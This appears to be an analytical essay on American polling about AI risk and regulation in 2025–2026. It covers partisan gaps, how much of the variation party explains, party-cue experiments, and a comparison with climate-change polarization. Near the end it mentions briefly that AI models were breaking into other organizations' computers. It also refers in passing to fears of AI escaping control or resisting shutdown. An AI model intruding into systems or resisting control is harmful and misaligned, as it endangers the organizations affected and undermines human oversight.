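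Annenberg presents the 65-point gap as a relative lack of polarization. It is smaller than the gap on immigration but far larger than the others in this section. Most respondents probably had opinions of Trump and Harris long before they had one about AI policy.

When pollsters let people reject both parties on AI, many do. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democratic Party more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% said neither could do a good job. Only about half of each party's supporters preferred their own party. In an April poll by Fox News (2026), 51% of voters picked the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, with 84% of Republicans choosing their own party. Voters look far more loyal in the Fox News poll, mostly because nearly everyone picked a side.

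In September, 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI and 67% disapproved, according to AP-NORC. That disapproval may come from a general dislike of Trump rather than fear of AI, since people who dislike him usually disapprove of his handling of any issue.

### How much of the variation does party account for?

Statisticians measure how well party predicts an individual's answer by the share of variation in answers that party accounts for, because the size of a gap between the parties doesn't measure this directly. The share is 0% when party is no help in predicting answers and 100% when it predicts them perfectly.

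Take Annenberg's question about Harris, leave out independents, and treat the two parties as equal in size. Give each person a 1 for saying that Harris would have done better and a 0 for any other answer. If a share *m* of everybody scores 1, the variation in the scores (their average squared distance from *m*) is *m* × (1 − *m*). Now suppose that everyone simply had their party's average score. Democrats would all be half the gap above the overall average and Republicans half the gap below it, so the variation would be half the gap, squared. Dividing the second amount by the first gives party's share:

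**share = (gap ÷ 2)² ÷ (*m* × (1 − *m*))**

For the Harris question, the gap is 0.73 − 0.08 = 0.65 and the overall average is 0.405. The share is 0.325² ÷ (0.405 × 0.595), or about 44%.

On whether government has done too little to regulate AI, the gap between the parties is 0.77 − 0.53 = 0.24 and the average is 0.65. Party therefore accounts for 0.12² ÷ (0.65 × 0.35), or about 6%, of the variance in answers.

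The first gap is less than three times as wide as the second, but party accounts for about seven times as much of the variation, because the formula squares the gap. Someone guessing people's answers without knowing their party would do best to guess that each person does not think Harris would have done better, and would be right about 60% of the time. Knowing the party raises that to about 83%. On regulation, knowing the party doesn't improve the guess, because the best guess is "too little" for both Democrats and Republicans.

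Treating the parties as equal in size makes little difference. The survey included 646 Democrats and 519 Republicans (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026), and using those numbers changes the 44% to 42% and leaves the 6% unchanged.

The same formula gives the following results for other questions.

| Question | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris would have regulated AI better | Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb.–March 2026 | 73% | 8% | 44% |
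| Government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 88% | 59% | 11% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb.–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | 6% |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 5% |
| Very concerned about AI | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 49% | 28% | 5% |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | Gallup | 88% | 79% | 1% |
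| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 59% | 52% | Under 1% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | Under 1% |

"Accounts for" here means only that the answers differ by party, whatever the reason. A gap can also matter politically even when the share is low. A difference of 24 points would decide almost any election, even though it is little help in predicting what a particular Republican thinks.

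### Party compared with age and sex

On several questions, men and women differ more than Democrats and Republicans do. Quinnipiac's March poll allows a fair comparison because the same people answered all of its questions. The table shows the gap on each answer in percentage points, calculated as Democrats minus Republicans, women minus men, and Gen Z minus baby boomers.

| Answer | Democrats minus Republicans | Women minus men | Gen Z minus boomers |
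|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about AI | 21 | 12 | −4 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 7 | 12 | −3 |
| AI will do more harm than good in health care | 10 | 17 | 7 |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 17 | 9 | 15 |
| Government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | 29 | 3 | 4 |

Republicans and Democrats differ most on how well the government is regulating AI, and less on how much harm they expect from it. Women, by contrast, expect more harm from AI than men do but are hardly more critical of the government's regulation. Among people with jobs, 26% of Republicans and 24% of Democrats were at least somewhat concerned that AI could make their own job obsolete, compared with 39% of women and 23% of men.

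Age matters a lot in other polls. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 30% of those 65 or older. That gap is more than three times the one between the parties. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in June 2026. Young adults started out less concerned than older people but caught up, even though they use AI more.

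Women and young people are more likely to be Democrats, so some of the party gap may be a gap between men and women, or the other way round. A regression can separate the two by estimating the effect of each characteristic while holding the others fixed. Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychological studies, ran one on overall concern about AI and found no statistically significant effect of political alignment and a modest effect of being a woman. All the personal characteristics together accounted for only 8% of the variation, so most of the disagreement was between people with similar characteristics.

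### Democrats moved too

Several organizations have asked the same question more than once, so it is possible to see which side changed.

| Answer | Dates | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023 → June 2025 | 46% → 51% | 59% → 50% |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | 2024 → Feb. 2026 | 54% → 74% | 70% → 61% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 2024 → Feb. 2026 | 59% → 65% | 60% → 53% |
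| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Feb.–March → June–July 2026 | 77% → 80% | 53% → 58% |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | Feb.–March → June–July 2026 | 57% → 69% | 39% → 54% |

The top three rows come from Pew and the bottom two from Annenberg. In all three Pew rows, Democrats became more worried or distrustful while Republicans became less so. Republicans moved slightly further on daily life and on companies, but Democrats moved more than twice as far on confidence in the government. On AI ending humanity, YouGov's figure for liberals rose 19 points while its figure for conservatives stayed the same. Much of the change was among Democrats, so it can't be explained only by Republicans falling into line behind Trump while Democrats kept judging the evidence as before.

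Republicans and Democrats moved in the same direction between Annenberg's two surveys. The small rise in support for more regulation could be due to chance, but the rise in opposition to data centers is too large to be. Many respondents must have changed their minds, because nearly everyone in the summer survey had also taken part in the spring one. Republicans moved 15 points in four months, toward Democrats' position and away from the president's.

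## Do people take their views of AI risk from their party or from the evidence?

Trump promoted data centers throughout the summer of 2026, but Republican opposition to them rose anyway. *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (Zapler, 2026) reports that he wrote in late August that a community would refuse one only if it wanted to end up "backwards and poor". A few weeks later, Republicans opposed having one nearby by 52% to 18%, according to UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026). The strongest MAGA supporters were closer to Trump's position, but even they opposed a local data center by 42% to 25%. Loyalty to Trump seems to make some difference, but far less than it would if his supporters simply took their opinions from him.

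But data centers are an unusually local issue, and people can judge the noise and the electricity bill for themselves. Most voters can't judge whether an AI model might escape its makers' control, so they have more reason to rely on someone else's opinion.

### Four explanations of a party gap

The simplest explanation is that people follow their leaders. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz tested this in *Follow the Leader?* (2012), using repeated interviews with the same voters. In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security taxes in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed the idea. As the campaign went on, voters' opinions of the plan matched their choice of candidate more closely. Few voters had switched candidates over the plan. Mostly, those who learned where the candidates stood adopted the view of the one they already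 preferred.

Dan Kahan, who studies how people perceive risk, argues instead that people adopt views that protect their standing in a group. A Republican in a conservative town can't affect whether AI escapes human control by having the right opinion about it, but he could lose friends if he sounds like a Democrat at church. A professor in a liberal town has the same incentive to sound alarmed. In a 2012 study of about 1,500 American adults, Kahan and colleagues found that people who were good with numbers and knew more science were more divided by cultural outlook over climate change. On this theory, education doesn't solve the problem, because clever people are better at finding reasons to believe what their friends believe.

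A party gap can also come from values people held before they heard of AI, such as a general distrust of regulation.

Finally, people may trust different sources. Suppose two voters both think there is a 10% chance that AI will escape human control, and then a well-known researcher warns that it will. One voter believes researchers are four times as likely to give such a warning if the danger is real, so she should raise her estimate to about 31%. The other believes researchers would give the warning either way, to attract funding, so he should stay at 10%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same warning, but their estimates now differ by 21 percentage points.

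The explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | If Trump decided that AI risk was real | Where the party gap should be widest |
|---|---|---|
| Following leaders | Republicans who heard about it would soon agree | Among people who know their party's position |
| Protecting a group identity | Republicans would agree once their friends did | Among committed partisans who are good at arguing |
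| Prior values | Little would change | On regulation, rather than on how dangerous AI is |
| Trust in sources | Republicans who trust him on AI would agree | Among people who follow different news and experts |

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same person, and not all of them involve ignoring the evidence. A voter who changes her view because of a warning from a source she trusts is using evidence, though that evidence is only as good as the source.

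### What experiments on party cues have found

Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013), in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, gave people strong and weak arguments for and against offshore drilling and a bill to give legal status to some young immigrants. When people heard nothing about the parties, or heard that the parties were not far apart, they tended to side with the stronger argument. When they heard that the parties were sharply divided, they followed their own party even if it had the weaker argument. They also became more confident in their opinions.

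Trump has taken both liberal and conservative positions on issues such as the minimum wage. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2019) told some Republicans about a conservative statement of his and others about a liberal one. On average, Republicans' own views moved in the direction of the statement they were told about.

People who follow a party leader can still be persuaded by arguments. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested messages on 24 policy issues, sometimes adding that Trump or Biden took the opposite view. The messages persuaded supporters who were told their leader disagreed about as much as supporters who weren't told. So a leader's position and an argument can each change opinion, and a voter who hears both may end up somewhere in between.

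None of these experiments was about AI. If their results carry over, people are most likely to follow their party over the evidence when they see the parties as sharply opposed, and many voters don't see them that way on AI. In July 2026, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. In October, 44% either trusted neither side to handle AI or weren't sure, compared with 20% on immigration, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026). Republican politicians also disagree in public about AI risk, so a Republican voter can find a senator who supports almost any position on it.

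### Is it just distrust of regulation?

If prior values explained the party gap on AI rules, that gap should be about as wide as the one on regulating business in general. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) allows this comparison because 2,257 likely voters answered both questions in November 2025.

| Government will not regulate enough | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
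| Business in general | 65% | 25% | 40 points |
| AI | 71% | 62% | 9 points |

Republicans were more willing to regulate AI than business in general. While 61% feared too much regulation of business, 62% feared too little regulation of AI, so at least 23% held both views. And 82% thought developers should have to meet minimum national safety standards before releasing new models.

The advocacy group Demand Progress campaigns against preemption, and "minimum national safety standards" are easy to support. The contrast between business and AI is more trustworthy than either number, because the two questions were worded almost identically. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from another advocacy group, cites a poll on 40 industries in which AI was the one Trump supporters most wanted to regulate.

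General distrust of regulation may still explain some of the remaining gap. It fits the 2021 survey of state legislators, in which the parties were similarly concerned about AI's social and ethical risks but far apart on formal regulation. It also fits the question of whether to accept strict rules if that meant losing the lead to China. In April 2026 more Republicans favored such rules than opposed them, but they were less keen than Democrats, according to Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. The question used the argument Trump and Sacks make most often, but most of their voters weren't persuaded by it.

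In some polls, Democrats are the unusual group. When Gallup asked about keeping AI safety rules even if AI development slows, independents gave the same answer as Republicans, and only Democrats differed. A theory that explains only why Republicans resist regulation would not account for this.

### Preemption with the parties' names attached

Demand Progress also asked about preemption several times, with and without naming the parties. When the question mentioned only a bill in Congress, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said states should be allowed to make their own AI laws, a gap of 10 points. In another question, Demand Progress told respondents that Republicans wanted to put preemption in the annual defense bill and that Democrats opposed it, and gave each party's argument. In response, 65% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans agreed more with the Democratic side, a gap of 33 points.

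Democrats also responded to who was behind the bill. When the question was neutral, 30% sided with preemption. After learning that the bill came mainly from Trump and some Republicans, only 15% wanted Democratic leaders to support it.

This looks like an effect of party cues, but the survey wasn't an experiment. The questions differed in more than the names, since the one about the defense bill also brought up national security and the practice of attaching unrelated measures to must-pass laws. A later question, on whether states should be free to add to a federal minimum, named no party and still produced a 23-point gap. Either the wording itself divided the parties, or respondents were still thinking about the fight they had just read about. Separating these explanations would require randomly assigning respondents to versions with and without the names.

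### Five quotations without their authors

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning think tank, came closer to a real experiment. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans in a national sample and six mostly Republican states. They acknowledged that the institute had publicly opposed preemption. They tried to keep the wording neutral, and a few respondents even complained that the survey was biased in favor of AI.

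They showed people statements by five public figures in random order, without saying who had made them.

| Author | Gist of the statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% | – |
| Josh Hawley | AI harms the working man and installs a rich elite | 44% | – |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and improve lives enormously | 38% | 18% |
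| David Sacks | Cut red tape so that American companies win | 35% | 21% |
| Marc Andreessen | AI may be the best thing civilization has made, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% | 31% |

Leaving out the names removes the most obvious party cue, so the results mainly measure how people react to the words. Accelerationism in Andreessen's own words persuaded only about a third of voters. But the comparison favors the pope, because hardly anybody opposes moral discernment. A fairer comparison would have paired Andreessen with someone saying that AI could kill everyone. The published text gives no breakdown by party, and no group saw the names, so it can't show how many Republicans would have liked Sacks's statement if they had known that he worked for Trump.

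A second test addressed party more directly. Each person heard about a Democratic or Republican candidate for Congress in their district who supported making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centers. Toscano and Stone chose both the party and the position at random, then asked whether the position made people more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Trump and Harris voters both said that support for liability made them more likely to vote for the candidate. Republicans nationally were roughly neutral about the other two positions.

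Republican voters' views on preemption differed by state. In the 17 states where Trump did best, they turned against Republican candidates who supported it, while in the most Democratic states they favored such candidates. If they were just following Trump, who had signed his order against state AI laws shortly before, Republican support for preemption should have been highest in his strongest states. Party could still explain the pattern, because preemption would mostly cancel laws written by Republicans in Utah and by Democrats in California. A Republican who wants his own party to make the rules therefore has good reason to oppose preemption in Utah and support it in California.

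Toscano and Stone conclude that "there are absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners for elected officials", which doesn't fit their own result for Republicans in Democratic states. But they advise caution about people's statements on how they would vote, and Lenz's finding that few voters change candidates over policy is another reason for it. The experiment also measures how a position affects a candidate's support. To find out how a politician affects voters' opinions of AI risk, someone would have to tell half the sample that Trump calls the danger a hoax and then ask everyone how worried they are.

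### Trump's posts as a natural test

Trump gave the public a version of that cue on September 14, 2026, when he called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. Exposure to his remark wasn't random, so simply comparing polls from before and after wouldn't show its effect. If worry fell among Republicans that month, it might have fallen among everyone for some other reason.

A standard way to deal with this is a difference-in-differences calculation, which uses one group to estimate what would have happened to the other:

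**effect = (change among Republicans) − (change among Democrats)**

Annenberg Public Policy Center survey data from the spring and summer of 2026 illustrate the method. Opposition to local data centers rose 15 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats, so the difference in differences is 3 points. Whatever turned people against data centers in those months affected both parties about equally. This supports the method's assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. Trump had not yet written the posts, so the comparison is also a trial run in which no effect was expected.

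In September and again on October 1–5, Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked people whether they viewed AI favorably. Net favorability is the share with a favorable view minus the share with an unfavorable one.

| | September | October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | −1 | +15 | +16 |
| All respondents | −9 | +1 | +10 |

The published report has no separate figures for Democrats, so the full calculation isn't possible, but the change among non-Republicans can be estimated. If Republicans were 40% of the sample, they contributed 0.4 × 16 = 6.4 points of the 10-point rise. The other 60% contributed the remaining 3.6 points, so their net favorability rose by 3.6 ÷ 0.6 = 6 points. The difference in differences is then 16 − 6 = 10 points. If Republicans were 30% of the sample, it is about 9.

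At first sight, this is what one would expect if Trump had reassured his supporters. There are good reasons to doubt it:

- **Chance.** If each wave had about 1,000 respondents, 400 of them Republicans, sampling error could move the 10-point estimate by about 17 points in either direction. The true effect could be zero.
- **September may be the odd month.** Republicans stood at +17 in December 2025, so October's +15 was close to their usual level. Overall, 49% viewed AI favorably in the earlier survey, reported in Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, compared with 42% in September and 46% in October. Bad news may have caused a dip that soon wore off.
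- **Older men moved more than Republicans did.** Their net favorability rose by 22 points. Many older men are Republicans, but a party cue should have moved Republicans most.
- **The dates are uncertain.** Navigator gives no dates for the September interviews. If some took place after September 14, that wave isn't a clean "before".

The AI companies' own warnings are the biggest problem for the calculation. Trump posted on a Monday, after a weekend in which, in Zapler's words, AI bosses "practically begged" his administration for help. Anthropic's Jacob Coxon had resigned publicly the week before, and Barack Obama was telling donors to make AI regulation a Democratic cause. The calculation removes the effect of such events only if they moved both parties equally, and they may not have. In the Demand Progress survey, 78% of Democrats but 58% of Republicans distrusted AI companies to give safety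 enough priority, so the same warning from a chief executive could easily have affected the two groups differently.

By the October wave, Trump had also signed the safety accord with the AI companies. A Republican who felt better about AI may have believed Trump that the danger was fake, or been glad he was doing something about a real one. Either of these opposite views of AI risk would raise AI's favorability. Perhaps neither mattered much, since 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the summit and the order renaming AI.

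In any case, someone can view AI favorably and still fear what future models could do.

Other polls can't reliably fill the gap, because different pollsters get very different answers. Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) had 30% of voters approving of Trump on AI, a mid-September survey had 19%, and Navigator had 33% in early October. Differences in question wording, sampling, and how easy it was to answer "not sure" are a much more likely explanation than opinion falling and recovering that much within three months. UMass Poll asked the same question in March and September, and the share who said Trump was handling AI poorly rose 7 points, to 57%. But it released the September result on the day of the posts, so they can't have caused the rise.

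From 2023 to 2026, the share of liberals who told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity rose 19 points, while the share of conservatives fell 1 point. The difference in differences is −20 points. Reported alone, that figure would look like a large calming effect on conservatives, because even a perfectly calculated difference in differences doesn't show which side changed its views.

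### Two days after the posts

*Trump and AI* (2026) is a survey of 1,007 likely voters from September 15–16. The results sheet doesn't list a pollster or sponsor. Tavern Research probably conducted the survey, because the sheet's layout, wording and description of the sample closely match the toplines of Tavern's November survey for Demand Progress. The sponsor is unknown. The margin of error is 4 points overall and larger for each party.

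| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump as president | 4% | 77% |
| Approve of his AI policy | 4% | 40% |
| Disapprove of his AI policy | 86% | 18% |
| Not sure about his AI policy | 10% | 42% |
| Put safety first in AI | 80% | 73% |
| Put innovation first in AI | 10% | 18% |

Among Republicans, 77% approved of Trump and 73% put safety ahead of innovation, so at least half did both. They could approve of the president without sharing his priorities, at least as he had described them that week.

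But most of the drop from 77% to 40% comes from Republicans who weren't sure, not from Republicans who had turned against Trump over AI. Among those with an opinion, about 69% approved of his AI policy. Many may also not have known Trump's position, so they could neither follow it nor notice that they disagreed with it. Only 42% of Republicans thought he put innovation first, while 28% thought he put safety first and the rest didn't know.

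Democrats had far fewer doubts. Just 4% approved of Trump's AI policy, the same share that approved of Trump. Yet 34% couldn't say whether he put innovation or safety first. Since 86% disapproved of his policy, at least 20% of Democrats must have disapproved without being able to answer that basic question. They may have had other objections, such as the data centers, but it looks very much as if many were judging Trump himself rather than his policy.

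The survey was conducted only once, so it can't show whether the posts changed anything. Two days is also a short time for news to reach people who don't follow politics. "Safety" could mean protecting children from chatbots, so the 73% doesn't measure how many Republicans feared an AI takeover.

### Should it worry you to agree with your party about everything?

In *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* (2020), the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi asks what a partisan should conclude if she holds all of her party's positions. He points out that American parties disagree about many questions that have nothing to do with one another. Knowing whether tariffs raise prices, for example, doesn't help you work out whether an advanced AI would resist being shut down.

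If the parties disagree on ten such questions, each with two possible answers, a Democrat who is 90% sure of her party's answer to each one expects Democrats to be right about nine of them and Republicans to be right about one. Somebody who answered by flipping a coin would get five right on average, and would get one or fewer right only about 1% of the time.

A Democrat who is sure of her party's ten answers can't explain Republicans' views just by saying they are badly informed. If they were only uninformed, they would be guessing and would get half the answers right. She has to explain why they would do much worse than that on unrelated questions. Joshi thinks a believable explanation is hard to find, so the Democrat should be less confident. A Republican who is sure of his party's ten answers has the same problem.

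One reply is that the questions are related. Someone who distrusts government will oppose many kinds of regulation, and if his distrust is justified, he will be right about many of them for the same reason. This reply works fairly well for light regulation and tax cuts, but not for the dismissal of AI risk, because how a machine behaves doesn't depend on how well Washington writes rules.

Another reply is that one side may rely on a source that misleads it about everything. If a party's voters got all their facts from one dishonest broadcaster, they could be right less often than a coin flip. This is possible, and it is the best answer to Joshi's challenge. But each party says this about the other, so a partisan needs independent evidence that it is true of her opponents and not of her own side. This explanation is especially hard to defend on AI because the people warning about a takeover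 include Elon Musk and Steve Bannon, while some Democrats think the warnings are marketing.

Some partisans surely examined each issue separately and only then joined the party that agreed with them. Andreessen, for example, published his optimism about AI before he endorsed Trump. But if Converse was right that most people receive their political views as a ready-made package, few voters can honestly claim to have done this for ten issues.

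Joshi's argument applies much more strongly to politicians and activists than to ordinary voters. A Republican who likes Trump, opposes most business regulation and wants AI models tested before release has not adopted all of his side's positions, and the polls suggest that many Republicans are like him. The argument applies fully to a commentator who supports tariffs, low taxes and Trump and is certain that fear of AI is a hoax, and equally to one who opposes all three and is certain that AI will kill everyone. Both have reason to be less confident, and therefore to look at AI risk again, preferably with evidence that doesn't come through a party, but neither needs to adopt a view halfway between the two.

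### A borrowed opinion can be true

None of this shows that the opinions people get from their party are false, just as a donor's motives for funding a warning don't show that the warning is false.

When two parties give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, only one answer is right, but millions of people on each side believe their party's answer out of loyalty. They can't tell from their motives whether their belief is true. They lack a good reason to be confident in it, because they would probably have believed it whether or not it was true.

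Partisans on both sides would benefit from asking what they would have thought if Trump had demanded a halt to AI and Obama had called the fear of it a scam. If they would have thought the opposite of what they think now, that suggests their view depends on their party, but it doesn't show whether the view is right.

### Is AI becoming another climate change?

Climate change is the best-known scientific question that came to divide Americans by party. In *A Widening Gap* (2008), the sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright traced the change in Gallup's polls. In 1997, about half of each party said that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans.

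On climate change, Democrats moved further than Republicans, as liberals have on AI and extinction. Republicans may have been reacting to Democrats as much as to their own leaders. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found in *Party Cues in the News* (2021) that news coverage carried more messages about climate change from Democratic politicians than from Republican ones, and that Republicans grew more skeptical after hearing the Democratic messages. If AI follows the same course, Obama's advice to his party's donors could do as much to make Republicans dismiss AI risk as anything Trump posts.

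Today's disagreement among Republicans doesn't rule this out either. In 2008 the Republican presidential nominee, John McCain, still wanted to cap greenhouse gas emissions. A few years later, hardly anyone in his party held that position.

The comparison with climate change also fails because AI researchers disagree widely about whether AI could take over. A Republican who doubts it and a Democrat who fears it can both cite eminent scientists, whereas a politician who denies that people are warming the planet is rejecting what nearly all climate scientists think.

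Oil companies spent years funding efforts to cast doubt on climate change, while the heads of the leading AI companies have warned the public about their own products. That makes it harder for voters to use dislike of big business as a guide. Someone who distrusts AI companies may conclude that AI is dangerous because those companies built it, or may dismiss the danger because the warnings come from them.

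Evidence about AI also arrives much faster than evidence about climate change. The climate changes over decades, and a voter can blame any single hot summer on chance. AI models were already breaking into other organizations' computers in 2026. If one of them shuts down a hospital, Republicans who believed Trump will find it hard to keep calling the danger a hoax. Democrats who expected a catastrophe should become less worried if several years pass with far more powerful models and no serious accident.
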